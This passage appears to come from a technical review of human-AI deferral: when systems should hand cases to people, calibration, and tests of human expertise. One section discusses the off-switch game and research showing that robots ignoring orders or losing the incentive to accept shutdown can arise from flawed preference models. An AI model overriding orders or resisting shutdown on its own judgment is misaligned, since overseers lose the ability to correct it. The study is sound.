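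The advantage was much larger when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images, the single network's team reached 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for the two-model team. This matters in medicine, where records with both a reliable diagnosis and an independent human answer are expensive to collect.

Mozannar and Sontag also ran a test with CIFAR10H that was more realistic than simulating a person who knows half of a subject perfectly and nothing about the other half. CIFAR10H has about 50 labels from crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) for each of 10,000 images. They drew one label at random for each image to represent an average annotator, who was right 95.2% of the time. The human-AI team reached 96.3%, and the AI was 99.2% accurate on the roughly half of the images that it kept. The two-model method reached 95.1%, no better than the annotator alone. Because the annotator was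 highly accurate, this test provides little evidence about deferring to a weaker human.

In their test on offensive tweets, they measured how much more often each decision-maker wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the AI and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.45 for a team that used the two-model method. Because the rule changes which groups get which decision-maker, deferral can produce a larger disparity than either partner has alone, and average accuracy would hide it.

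### Estimating the size of the human's lead

The simple rule depends only on whether the human or the AI is more likely to be right. If each deferral has a cost, the size of the human's lead also matters, such as whether it is 2 percentage points or 10. A hospital that wants to tell a doctor "you are likely to be right about this patient" also needs an accurate probability that the doctor is right.

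Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that Mozannar and Sontag's network does not supply a valid estimate of h(x), the probability that the human is right. At the minimum of the loss, the network gives "defer" a share of h(x) / (1 + h(x)), so dividing that share by one minus itself recovers h(x). A share of 42%, for example, gives 0.42 / 0.58, or about 72%. But a network in training can give "defer" a share above 50%, and the formula then gives a probability above 100%.

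On CIFAR-10, Verma and Nalisnick simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the others. For 39.4% of the test images, the network estimated the expert's chance of being right at more than 100%. After they rounded those estimates down to 100%, the network's estimates were too high, with a calibration error of 7.6 percentage points. Calibration error is the average gap between the estimated probability and how often the expert was right.

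Their solution is to make each output a separate yes-or-no prediction, such as whether the image shows a cat, whether it shows a horse, or whether the expert will be right. The outputs no longer have to add up to a fixed total, so the last one estimates h(x) directly and always stays between 0 and 100%. The new loss is also consistent. It cut the calibration error to 3.0 points, and its accuracy was at least comparable to the older method's on tasks that included diagnosing skin lesions and classifying galaxies. Verma and Nalisnick warn that this type of classifier may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are rare, which is common in medicine.

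### Why the best rule can be hard to compute

A consistent loss guarantees the optimal decisions only if the model is flexible enough to represent them. Developers with little data often choose simple models, such as a linear classifier, which separates two answers with a straight line or, when each case has more than two measurements, a flat boundary. Mozannar and colleagues studied a system with a linear classifier and a linear rejector. They assumed that some pair of boundaries makes the system perfect and asked whether an algorithm can find that pair.

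Unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists think is false, provably no efficient algorithm can in general find a perfect pair of linear classifier and deferral rule when one exists, or even guarantee a pair noticeably better than a coin flip. Without deferral, finding a perfect linear classifier is easy when one exists.

The proof uses a human who always answers "no." The system can then output "yes" only if the rejector keeps the case and the classifier labels it "yes," so the "yes" cases are those on the right side of both the rejector's and the classifier's boundaries. Other researchers had already shown that learning such a region from examples is hard. An algorithm that could always find a good classifier and rejector would also solve that problem.

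The result concerns the worst case and doesn't rule out useful systems. Mozannar and colleagues formulated the linear problem so that commercial optimization software can solve it exactly for moderately sized datasets. The formulation can also limit deferrals or require equal error rates across groups. For larger problems, they designed another surrogate loss. If a perfect pair exists and training reaches this loss's minimum, it is guaranteed to produce a perfect pair. The earlier methods they tested all failed to find a good pair in a simple synthetic problem where a perfect linear one existed.

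A related difficulty arises when the AI narrows down the human's options instead of handing over the whole decision. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) study systems that require a human to choose from a short list of answers. In their example, the AI correctly assigns probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% to three possible diagnoses. The human never confuses the second with the third but often mistakes either one for the first. With all three on the list, the human is right 49% of the time. The best list leaves out the first diagnosis, even though it is the most likely. The human is then right whenever the second or third diagnosis is correct, which is 60% of the time.

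The usual way of building such lists starts with the AI's most probable answer and adds others in order of probability, so it can never produce that list. De Toni and colleagues proved that finding the best list is *NP-hard*, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They also proved that even a rough approximation is hard to guarantee. Their simple step-by-step method came close to the best list in simulations. Like the deferral rule, it requires a record of the human's mistakes as well as the AI's.

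### Choosing what the human gets to see

So far we have treated h(x), the human's chance of being right, as fixed, but it also depends on what information the human has. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the system choose both who handles a case and what extra information that expert receives, such as retrieved documents. The system must make both choices before seeing the information, and each expert and each source may have a fee. The optimal rule finds the best source for each expert, counting "no advice" as an option, and then picks the expert with the lowest total of expected error and fees.

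An expert who would lose to the AI without help can therefore be the best choice with it. Suppose a test result would raise the second human's accuracy on the hard cases from 60% to 75%, and costs as much as 0.03 of a wrong answer. The human's net score would be 72%, against the AI's 66%. Sending them all 200 hard cases with the test would give 918 right answers instead of 900. (This assumes that the AI could not use the test result itself. If it could, the fair comparison would be with the AI's accuracy after seeing it.)

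Montreuil and colleagues show that training such a system by multiplying one loss for choosing the expert by another for choosing the advice can lead it to the wrong expert. In their example, the first expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with an expensive source, while the second has 0.20 either way. The system should use the first expert without advice. But one common form of the combined loss scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of their two costs, which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. The system chooses the second, which has the lower score, because the first expert's score includes an expensive option that expert would never use.

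Their own method starts with one expert's unaided answer, which is available for every training case. Using this expert as a reference, it estimates how often each combination of expert and advice is wrong on the cases the reference expert gets right, and how often on the cases the reference expert gets wrong. For example, if those two rates are 10% and 60%, and the reference expert is wrong 20% of the time, the combination's overall error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. Training records without the paid advice still help to estimate the reference expert's error rate. On two datasets, one for fact-checking with retrieved evidence, the full version of the method had the lowest average loss at every fee they tested.

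### The most accurate AI may not be the best partner

Under the optimal rule, the AI gives its most probable answer on every case it keeps, whatever the human's strengths. A system that could do as well as possible on every kind of case would have no reason to adapt to its partner. Real systems have limited data and capacity, so improving on one kind of case can make them worse on another. It then makes sense to give up accuracy on the cases the human will handle in order to improve on the rest.

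Mozannar and Sontag illustrated this with two groups of cases and a linear classifier that could not fit both. The simulated expert did as well as possible on one group, so the classifier only needed to learn the other. In 200 randomly generated versions of the problem, training the classifier to account for the expert made the team 6.4 points more accurate on average than training it separately. The gain appeared only when the classifier's training ignored every case the expert had got right.

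In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) tried this with recorded human answers. In one task, classifying galaxies, they used a single volunteer's answer as the human's answer and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers as the truth. In the other, pathologists working under time pressure looked for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Wilder and colleagues compared AI systems trained for their own accuracy with systems trained jointly with the rule for consulting the human. They scored each human-AI team on its errors plus a penalty for each consultation.

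On the galaxies, joint training reduced the simplest models' total loss by between 22% and 73%, depending on the penalty for consulting a person. For larger models, the average reduction was about 9%. On the cancer slides, it reduced the larger models' loss by about 2% or not at all. Joint training therefore helped most when the AI was too simple to learn the whole task. It also helped more when Wilder and colleagues counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm, because the AI then had to choose more carefully which errors to avoid.

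In the cancer task, about 68% of the pathologists' errors fell within a group containing only 10% of the slides. The separately trained AI was wrong on 29% of that group, and the jointly trained AI on none. However, the jointly trained AI made more errors on a group where the pathologists were almost perfect. The dataset had only 127 slides, so the first group had about 13, and the improvement there may come from as few as four.

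Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, studied a person who sees the AI's answer and confidence and either accepts the answer or solves the case alone. A right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs β points, and solving the case costs λ points of effort. If the person is right with probability a, accepting pays off when the AI's confidence is at least

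a − λ / (1 + β)

If the human is always right, and β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 75%. The AI's accuracy on cases below that threshold doesn't affect the team's payoff, because the person will solve those cases anyway. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained AI systems to maximize the team's payoff instead of the AI's own accuracy.

On an artificial dataset built to illustrate the idea, a linear model's own accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.3%, while the team's average payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654. The results on real data were much weaker. On four datasets about credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the team's actual payoff fell with both types of model Bansal and colleagues tried. The expected payoff, which gives the AI partial credit according to the probability it assigned to the right answer, usually rose. When they reduced these datasets to two features and searched exhaustively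 for the best linear model, the actual payoff on new cases rose in only two of the four, by less than 0.01. Their work shows that the most accurate AI need not be the best partner, but gives little reason to expect a practical gain from this kind of retraining.

Limited capacity is not the only reason to specialize. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025), the human and the machine each see different information, and the human decides whether to hand over a case without reviewing the machine's answer. In one example there are 16 equally common situations. The human can see only which row a situation is in, and the machine can see only the column. The first four rows of the table give the correct answer in each situation, and the last two give the answers of two possible machines:

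| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Machine designed to work alone | 14 | 12 | 40 | 10 |
| Machine designed as a partner | 5.33 | 2.67 | 40 | 0 |

The loss is the squared distance from the correct answer. The best machine for working alone gives the average of each column. But the human always knows the answer in row 3 and never hands over those cases, so including them only distorts the machine's averages. The machine designed as a partner leaves row 3 out of its averages. With either machine, the human hands over rows 1, 2 and 4. The team's average loss is 54.5 with the first machine and 5.3 with the second.

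The second machine would do worse working alone, with an average loss of about 268, compared with 202 for the first. An AI designed for a particular partner can therefore be a bad choice if the organization later removes the human, or if people start handing it cases that the designer expected them to keep.

Greenwood and colleagues prove that a team with the best standalone machine can do arbitrarily worse than a team with the best partner, and that finding the best partner is NP-hard in general. The search is manageable in some situations, such as when the human or the machine observes only a few features. A designer could also release a machine, see which cases people hand over, retrain it on those cases and repeat. In the paper's simulations, this often came close to the best partner but did not always find it. The paper's model assumes that the human knows, for each kind of case they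 can recognize, whether they or the machine will do better on average.

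## What the human must know that the AI does not

If an AI made the best possible use of everything it can observe about a case, nobody with the same observations could be right more often. So if a person who is less accurate overall is more accurate on some kind of case, they must know something the AI doesn't observe, or make better use of what they both observe. The exception is when the person has the authority to decide the right answer.

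### Information, processing and authority

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) names two sources of a human advantage over the AI: *information asymmetry*, where the two receive different information, and *capability asymmetry*, where they process the same information differently.

One study of information asymmetry used house prices. An AI estimated each price from a table of data, and people saw both its estimate and a photograph of the house. Suppose two houses have identical entries in the table, but the photograph of one shows a collapsing roof. The AI has to give both houses the same price, so even someone who is generally bad at pricing houses could correct the estimate for the damaged one. The AI can also have information that people lack. For example, a driver can't see the laser measurements that a driver-assistance system uses.

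The study of capability asymmetry used image classification, where people and AI look at the same picture. An AI model depends on its training images, while a person draws on a lifetime of experience and may need only a few examples of something new. In both studies, the teams did better than either the person or the AI alone. The type of asymmetry matters to anyone who would rather improve the AI than consult a person. Giving the AI photographs might close the gap in the house study, but closing a capability gap takes a better model or better training.

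*A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making to Investigate Human-ML Complementarity* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) compares how people and machine-learning systems define the task, what information they receive, how they process it and what output they give. The definition of the task is easy to overlook. A hospital might train an AI to predict which patients will return within 30 days, while its doctors are judging who would benefit from staying. If the hospital scores both on how well they predict returns, the doctors will look inaccurate partly because they were answering a different question.

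Sometimes people also have the right to decide what question the AI should answer. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) give people this authority over goals and fairness criteria. For example, a bank's AI might find that the bank approves loans at a lower rate for one group of applicants than for another. One fairness criterion requires equal approval rates, and another requires the same treatment for applicants who are equally likely to repay. If the groups repay at different rates, the bank generally can't satisfy both. Gonzalez and colleagues would have the AI search for such disparities, and have people choose the criterion and rule on the cases the AI flags. They divide the work this way because people can legitimately make trade-offs between values and answer for them, while an AI can't bear responsibility for harm.

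That is an argument about who should decide, and it doesn't show that people decide well. Gonzalez and colleagues themselves note that bias and social pressure affect human moral judgment. The authority is also limited, because once the bank has chosen a criterion, whether 10,000 past decisions meet it is a question with a right answer, and the AI may well be better at answering it.

### Testing for knowledge the algorithm lacks

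Comparing average accuracy can't show whether a person knows something the AI does not. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) explains why with a simple model, illustrated here with invented numbers. An outcome is the sum of two independent quantities: X, which is −10, −4, 4 or 10, and U, which is −1 or 1. The AI sees only X and predicts X, so it is always off by 1. An expert sees both quantities but notices only their signs, so she counts each as +1 or −1 and adds them. When X is 10 and U is 1, the outcome is 11 and the expert predicts 2.

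The expert is off by 3 or 9, always far more than the AI, so deferring to the expert would never help. But anyone who knows X can work out U from the expert's answer, and adding U to the AI's prediction would make it perfect.

To detect this kind of knowledge, Alur and colleagues designed a test that works as follows:

1. Pair up cases that look identical to the algorithm.
2. Count the human's errors across all the pairs.
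3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the human's two answers, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and see how often the shuffled answers do as well as the real ones.

If the person knows nothing beyond the algorithm's inputs, their answers should often do as well when shuffled between pairs of cases with identical inputs. If the real answers beat nearly all the shuffled ones, the person can tell apart cases that the algorithm can't.

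The researchers ran the test on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors commonly assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts, such as pulse, blood pressure and hemoglobin. The human answer was the physician's decision to admit the patient or send them home. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted sending a patient home as a mistake if the patient died or was readmitted within 30 days.

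The physicians' decisions were right for 55% of patients, while admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been right for 79%. That comparison is unfair to the physicians because they admit generously to avoid sending home someone who might die. They admitted 99% of the patients who needed it, and the rule would have admitted 73%.

The swap test avoids this problem because any swap that changes the number of errors adds or removes one missed patient and one needless admission together. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine inputs, swapping the physicians' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. It would have changed nothing in the other 956, where the two decisions or the two outcomes were the same. None of the 1,000 random shuffles did as well as the real decisions. A physician can ask about blood thinners, for example,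 which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the score.

This is strong evidence that the physicians knew something the score left out, though admission might itself make urgent treatment more likely. Alur and colleagues think this risk is limited, because a different specialist usually decides on treatment and the data include patients who came back. The score is also a simple sum from 2000, and a current AI that reads the patient's whole record might already have much of the information the physicians used.

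### Collapsed lungs on X-rays

No two X-rays are identical, so pairing them requires a looser standard of similarity. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) choose a set of algorithms and sort cases into groups within which each algorithm's predictions have almost no relationship to the outcome. They then check whether human judgments still predict the outcome inside each group.

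One study compared three radiologists with eight leading AI models on 500 chest X-rays, looking for a partly or fully collapsed lung. It used the majority view of five other radiologists as the correct answer. Overall, the radiologists and the models did about equally well. But all eight models answered "collapsed" for 148 patients, and the radiologists recognized some of the healthy lungs among them. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so the difference came from how they read the images rather than from extra information.

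The percentages in the paper fit only one split of these patients, 106 with a collapsed lung and 42 without, which gives the following counts:

| | Right on 106 collapsed | Right on 42 not collapsed | Right on all 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each AI model | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| First radiologist | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Second radiologist | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Third radiologist | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Deferring all 148 patients to the first or third radiologist would add only one correct answer, and deferring them to the second would lose nine. The paper treats the radiologists as better on this group because it uses a measure based on correlation, on which any model that gives every patient the same answer scores zero.

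The radiologists still know something the models do not. When the first radiologist saw a collapse, 89 of 113 patients (79%) had one. When that radiologist saw none, 17 of 35 (49%) still did. The models' predictions showed only that a patient belonged to a group in which 72% had a collapse. A doctor deciding whether to order another scan would want to know whether the chance is 79% or 49%. But because 49% is so close to half, answering "no" instead of "yes" for those 35 patients barely improves accuracy.

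Alur and colleagues prove a general result about this kind of improvement. Within each group, fitting a simple prediction to the human's judgment gives a lower squared error than any of the algorithms, by at least

4 × (covariance of the human's judgment and the outcome)²

apart from a small approximation term. For the first radiologist, this guarantees a reduction of about 0.012. The actual reduction on these patients is about 0.016, from 0.203 to 0.187.

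A similar result appeared when people guessed from photographs whether groups had got out of an escape room. An algorithm using 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human guessers. The human guesses still predicted the outcome within every subset of photographs that the algorithm treated alike. But before deferring a subset to people, a developer would need to check that people are right more often than the algorithm within it, which is a harder condition to meet.

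### Judging AI safety proposals

In August 2026, people were still better than the best AI models at choosing between research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researcher's favorite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The remaining models were not clearly better than chance.

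Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test had missed. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, the researcher was strongly confident in the judgment and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

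The human result depends heavily on these conditions. Before the discussions, and without selecting for confidence, researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of comparisons, barely more than chance. The 77% therefore describes clear cases, and a laboratory that asked one researcher for a quick opinion on two similar proposals shouldn't expect a result close to it.

Part of the models' deficit may come from misunderstanding the task. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall accuracy was 60%, so it must have been right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions told them not to. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

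Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, a model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so small differences between models mean little.

A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussions. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the test can't show whether the preferred proposals would have produced better results. Researchers who share the same training and fashions may agree with one another and all be wrong.

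People's advantage also doesn't extend to research judgment in general. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) cite broader analyses showing that AI can now direct its own research better than a human expert baseline. In their own test, the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist but mostly failed to pick better questions. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a research team would do better to ask people which question to study than to have them redesign the AI's experiments.

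### The off-switch game

Some decisions depend on what a particular person wants, and the AI may be unsure what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models this situation. An AI is considering an action worth U to a person, where U is negative if the person would rather it didn't happen. The AI can act, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

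If the person always decides correctly, waiting gives U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. The AI's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

gain = average of max(U, 0) − max(average of U, 0)

The averages are over the values of U that the AI considers possible. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for the person. If the AI is certain which it will be, the gain is zero, because the person can't tell it anything that would change its choice.

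But people make mistakes about what they want, so the gain also depends on how well they choose. Suppose an AI assistant could move someone's flight to an earlier time. It estimates a 60% chance that the person would like the change, which would be worth 10, and a 40% chance that they would dislike it, which would be worth −10. Moving the flight without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Asking a person who always chooses correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person chooses correctly 90% of the time, whichever answer is right, asking is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5.

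When a good change gains as much as a bad one loses, asking is better exactly when the person's chance of choosing correctly is higher than the AI's confidence. This is the deferral rule from the previous section, with the person's wishes as the right answer. The same person can therefore be worth asking at one level of confidence and not at another:

| Chance the person wants the change | Gain if wanted | Loss if unwanted | Value of acting | Value of asking |
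|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 95% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 10 | 100 | 4.5 | 8.05 |

In the second row, the AI does better by not asking, because the person would make more mistakes than the AI. In the third row, the AI is just as confident, but an unwanted change would be very harmful, so asking is worthwhile again. A person who errs more often than the AI can still be worth consulting if they would prevent most of the worst outcomes.

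*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, a robot that infers those preferences can do better than one that follows every order. Suppose someone has a fixed preference between two routes to work but asks for the preferred one only 80% of the time. An obedient car takes the preferred route on 80% of days. If the first nine requests are for the coastal route and the tenth is for the highway, a car that started from even odds could calculate that the chance the person prefers the highway is about 1 in 65,000. Ignoring the tenth request would almost certainly give the person what they want.

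That conclusion depends on the car having the right model of the person. Perhaps they asked for the highway because they had heard that the coastal road was closed, or because they had changed jobs. If the car's model doesn't include such reasons, it will treat a sensible order as a mistake and ignore it. Milli and colleagues also found that robots do worse when their models leave out something the person cares about, and they suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) gives examples in which an error in the AI's model of human preferences removes its incentive to obey a shutdown order, so the AI would be confident in its own judgment when a person needed to stop it.

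### Are people always right about their own preferences?

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human-AI Complementarity* that there will always be some cases where people are more accurate than AI. They write that humans are "definitionally more accurate" about human preferences than anything else is. Their experiment does not test this claim because it was about checking facts, which don't depend on what anyone wants.

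The claim holds if the right answer is whatever the person chooses. Someone who picks blue paint over green can't be wrong about which one they picked. But deferring to them doesn't correct an error in the usual sense, because there was no right answer until they chose. An experiment also can't compare the person's accuracy with the AI's, since the person would score 100% however carelessly they chose.

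If the right answer is the one the person will be glad of later, the person can get it wrong. Someone may choose blue paint and regret it within a week, and an AI with data on how thousands of similar customers felt about their choices might predict the regret. The off-switch game uses this second meaning of "right answer" when it allows for people who choose badly. The definitional argument therefore can't guarantee that asking people will make them better off, though they may still be entitled to choose their own paint.

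The argument is weaker still when one person judges on behalf of others. The researchers in the TASTE study were, in effect, predicting what another researcher would prefer. Without discussion or selection, they were right 53% of the time, so being human gave them no special access to a colleague's preferences. An AI given much of a group's writing could predict the group's wishes better than an official or a paid rater who has never met its members.

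Jain and colleagues also make a more modest argument that doesn't depend on the definition. Human values change, and an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without consulting them. This is another case of information asymmetry, because no earlier data contain people's reactions to the new situation. The AI therefore has a reason to ask the people a decision affects, and to ask again when their circumstances change, but not to hand them every case that resembles one they have already settled.

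## Why calibrated confidence may not find the right cases

A person who knows something the AI doesn't can help only if the right cases reach them. The optimal rule compares the AI's chance of being right with the person's. Confidence-based routing uses only the AI's chance, which is much simpler because developers need no data on how the person performs. But the AI can be unsure about a case and still be more likely than the person to get it right.

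Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, make the same comparison as the optimal rule, using a "triage score" equal to the human's expected error minus the algorithm's. In a yes-or-no diagnosis, the algorithm's output gives a rough estimate of its own error. If it puts the chance of disease at m, the estimate is m(1 − m), which is largest at 50% and shrinks to zero as m approaches 0 or 100%. But the output doesn't show how often a doctor would be wrong. Raghu and colleagues therefore trained separate models to predict the algorithm's errors and the doctors', which worked better than the simple formula.

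### When a threshold helps

Deferral can change the result only on the cases that go to the human, so

gain = share of cases deferred × (human accuracy on them − AI accuracy on them)

If the AI is calibrated, its accuracy on the deferred cases equals its average confidence in them. Suppose a team defers 10% of its cases to people, the AI's average confidence in those cases is 60%, and people get 80% of them right. Deferring then raises overall accuracy by 0.1 × (80 − 60) = 2 percentage points.

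Raising the threshold slightly above c sends cases with confidence c to the human too. A calibrated AI gets a share c of those cases right, so deferring them helps only if the human's accuracy on them is above c. The threshold should therefore be where the human's accuracy and the AI's confidence cross.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, give the same condition for yes-or-no questions. If a calibrated AI puts the probability of "yes" at x, its more likely answer is right with probability max{x, 1 − x}. The AI should decide alone wherever this exceeds V(x), people's accuracy on questions given that probability. They measured V(x) in a fact-checking experiment where people saw x, but the same comparison applies when people answer without seeing it.

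Suppose a calibrated AI sorts 1,000 skin lesions into several types and gets 900 right. Two dermatologists, Anna and Ben, each get 800 right. Anna's accuracy is 80% whatever the AI's confidence:

| AI confidence | Cases | AI right | Anna right | Change if deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 594 | 480 | −114 |
| 82% | 300 | 246 | 240 | −6 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 80 | +20 |

Deferring the 100 least certain cases to Anna raises the total from 900 to 920. Deferring the 82% cases as well would lower it to 914. That is still better than the AI alone, so a team that checked only whether it beat the AI wouldn't notice that its threshold was too high.

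Ben struggles with the same lesions as the AI:

| AI confidence | Cases | AI right | Ben right | Change if deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 594 | 540 | −54 |
| 82% | 300 | 246 | 210 | −36 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 50 | −10 |

With Ben, every threshold makes the team less accurate. The AI's confidence is the same in both tables, so improving its confidence estimates would not show whether the clinic employs Anna or Ben.

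*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows when a confidence threshold does as well as the optimal rule. The paper studies AI models that pass cases to models that use more compute, but the mathematics also applies to a human partner. A threshold is enough if ranking cases by the AI's confidence gives the same order as ranking them by the AI's lead over its partner. This condition holds when the partner's accuracy is constant, like Anna's.

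Calibrated confidence may not identify the cases where a specialist does better than the AI. Suppose 100 of the 300 cases at 82% confidence are scalp lesions, and Ben gets 95 of them right while the AI gets 82. Deferring only the scalp lesions to Ben would add 13 right answers. No confidence threshold can select only those cases, because the AI is equally confident about the other 200, where Ben gets only 115 right.

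Jitkrittum and colleagues also point out that some cases have unreliable labels. If the recorded diagnosis of a blurry photograph is close to random, the AI will be unsure and a confidence threshold will send the case to a person. This wastes the person's time, because they can't predict the label much better than chance either.

Ben's table resembles a result from Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). They gave people and GPT-5-mini questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, reading long documents and detecting deception. On a test set of 122 questions chosen because the AI was unsure of them, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people 28.4%. Sending all of these questions to people would have produced about 9 fewer right answers per hundred.

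Yes-or-no questions are a special case, because a calibrated AI's chosen answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right. Where its confidence is exactly 50%, deferring to anyone who does better than chance on those questions will improve accuracy, but the gain may be tiny. If the AI's confidence is 50% on 4% of questions and people get 55% of those right, the team gains 0.2 percentage points. Where the AI's confidence is 56%, deferring to people who are right 55% of the time would make the team slightly worse. People also may not beat chance on the questions where the AI is at 50%, because they may find them impossible too.

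### Calibration and discrimination

For a threshold to work, the AI's confidence must also differ between right and wrong answers, which calibration does not guarantee. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of an AI that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. This AI is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold would defer either every case to people or none.

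*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it with AUROC, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. If you draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has higher confidence, AUROC is how often you would win. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and a score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

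Yona and colleagues report that AUROC is usually between 0.70 and 0.85 when language models answer factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce wrong answers to 5% of all questions, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. In 1,000 questions, it would withhold 200 wrong answers and 390 right ones. A person given those 590 questions would have to get more than 66% of them right to improve on the AI.

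With an AUROC of 0.85, the model would have to withhold about 28% (210) of its right answers. The person would then need to get only about 51% of the deferred questions right. Better discrimination therefore makes it easier for a less accurate person to help. If AUROC were 1, a team could defer only the AI's errors, and even a very weak partner could not make the results worse.

Developers can improve an AI's calibration without changing which answers it is least confident in. If answers at 90% confidence are right only 75% of the time, developers can relabel 90% as 75%. This helps them choose a sensible threshold for deferring to people, but the same answers still rank lowest.

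In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models' stated confidence distinguished their correct answers from their incorrect ones on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. The AUROC was 0.73 for Anthropic's Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini. Rescaling the confidence scores reduced the overall calibration error but did not consistently improve this discrimination. Agreement among three human raters was no better at distinguishing correct human answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.64.

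After rescaling, confidence was still off by 14 to 18 points within individual datasets. Pooling the data hides some of this error because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose an AI's answers at 80% confidence are right 95% of the time in fact-checking but 65% of the time in detecting deception. Over an equal mix of the two, the AI is calibrated. A person who gets 75% of both right should take the deception cases and leave the fact-checking to the AI, but a single confidence threshold would defer both kinds of case or neither. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the AI's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50 on deception tasks, so it didn't help choose which of those cases to defer.

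Even when a model's confidence helps identify its likely errors, deferring won't improve accuracy if the partner is too weak. *System Switch* (2026) tested fast AI models that could pass decisions in a game to a slower reasoning model. One fast model, trained for the task, was more accurate than the reasoning model. Passing on its least confident decisions worked better than passing on random ones, so its confidence was informative. But the pair was not more accurate than the trained model alone at any deferral rate.

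### Errors the AI is sure about

Some cases that only the human would get right never reach the human because the AI is confident in its wrong answer. In the example with Anna, the best threshold defers only the cases at 60% confidence, which contain 40 of the AI's 100 errors. The AI keeps the cases with the other 60 errors. If Anna is as accurate on the AI's errors as on everything else, she would get 48 of those 60 right. The accuracy ceiling is 98%, but the best threshold gives the team only 92%.

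A calibrated AI is rarely wrong when it is 99% confident, but language models can be wrong more often. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found that models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) found such errors in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

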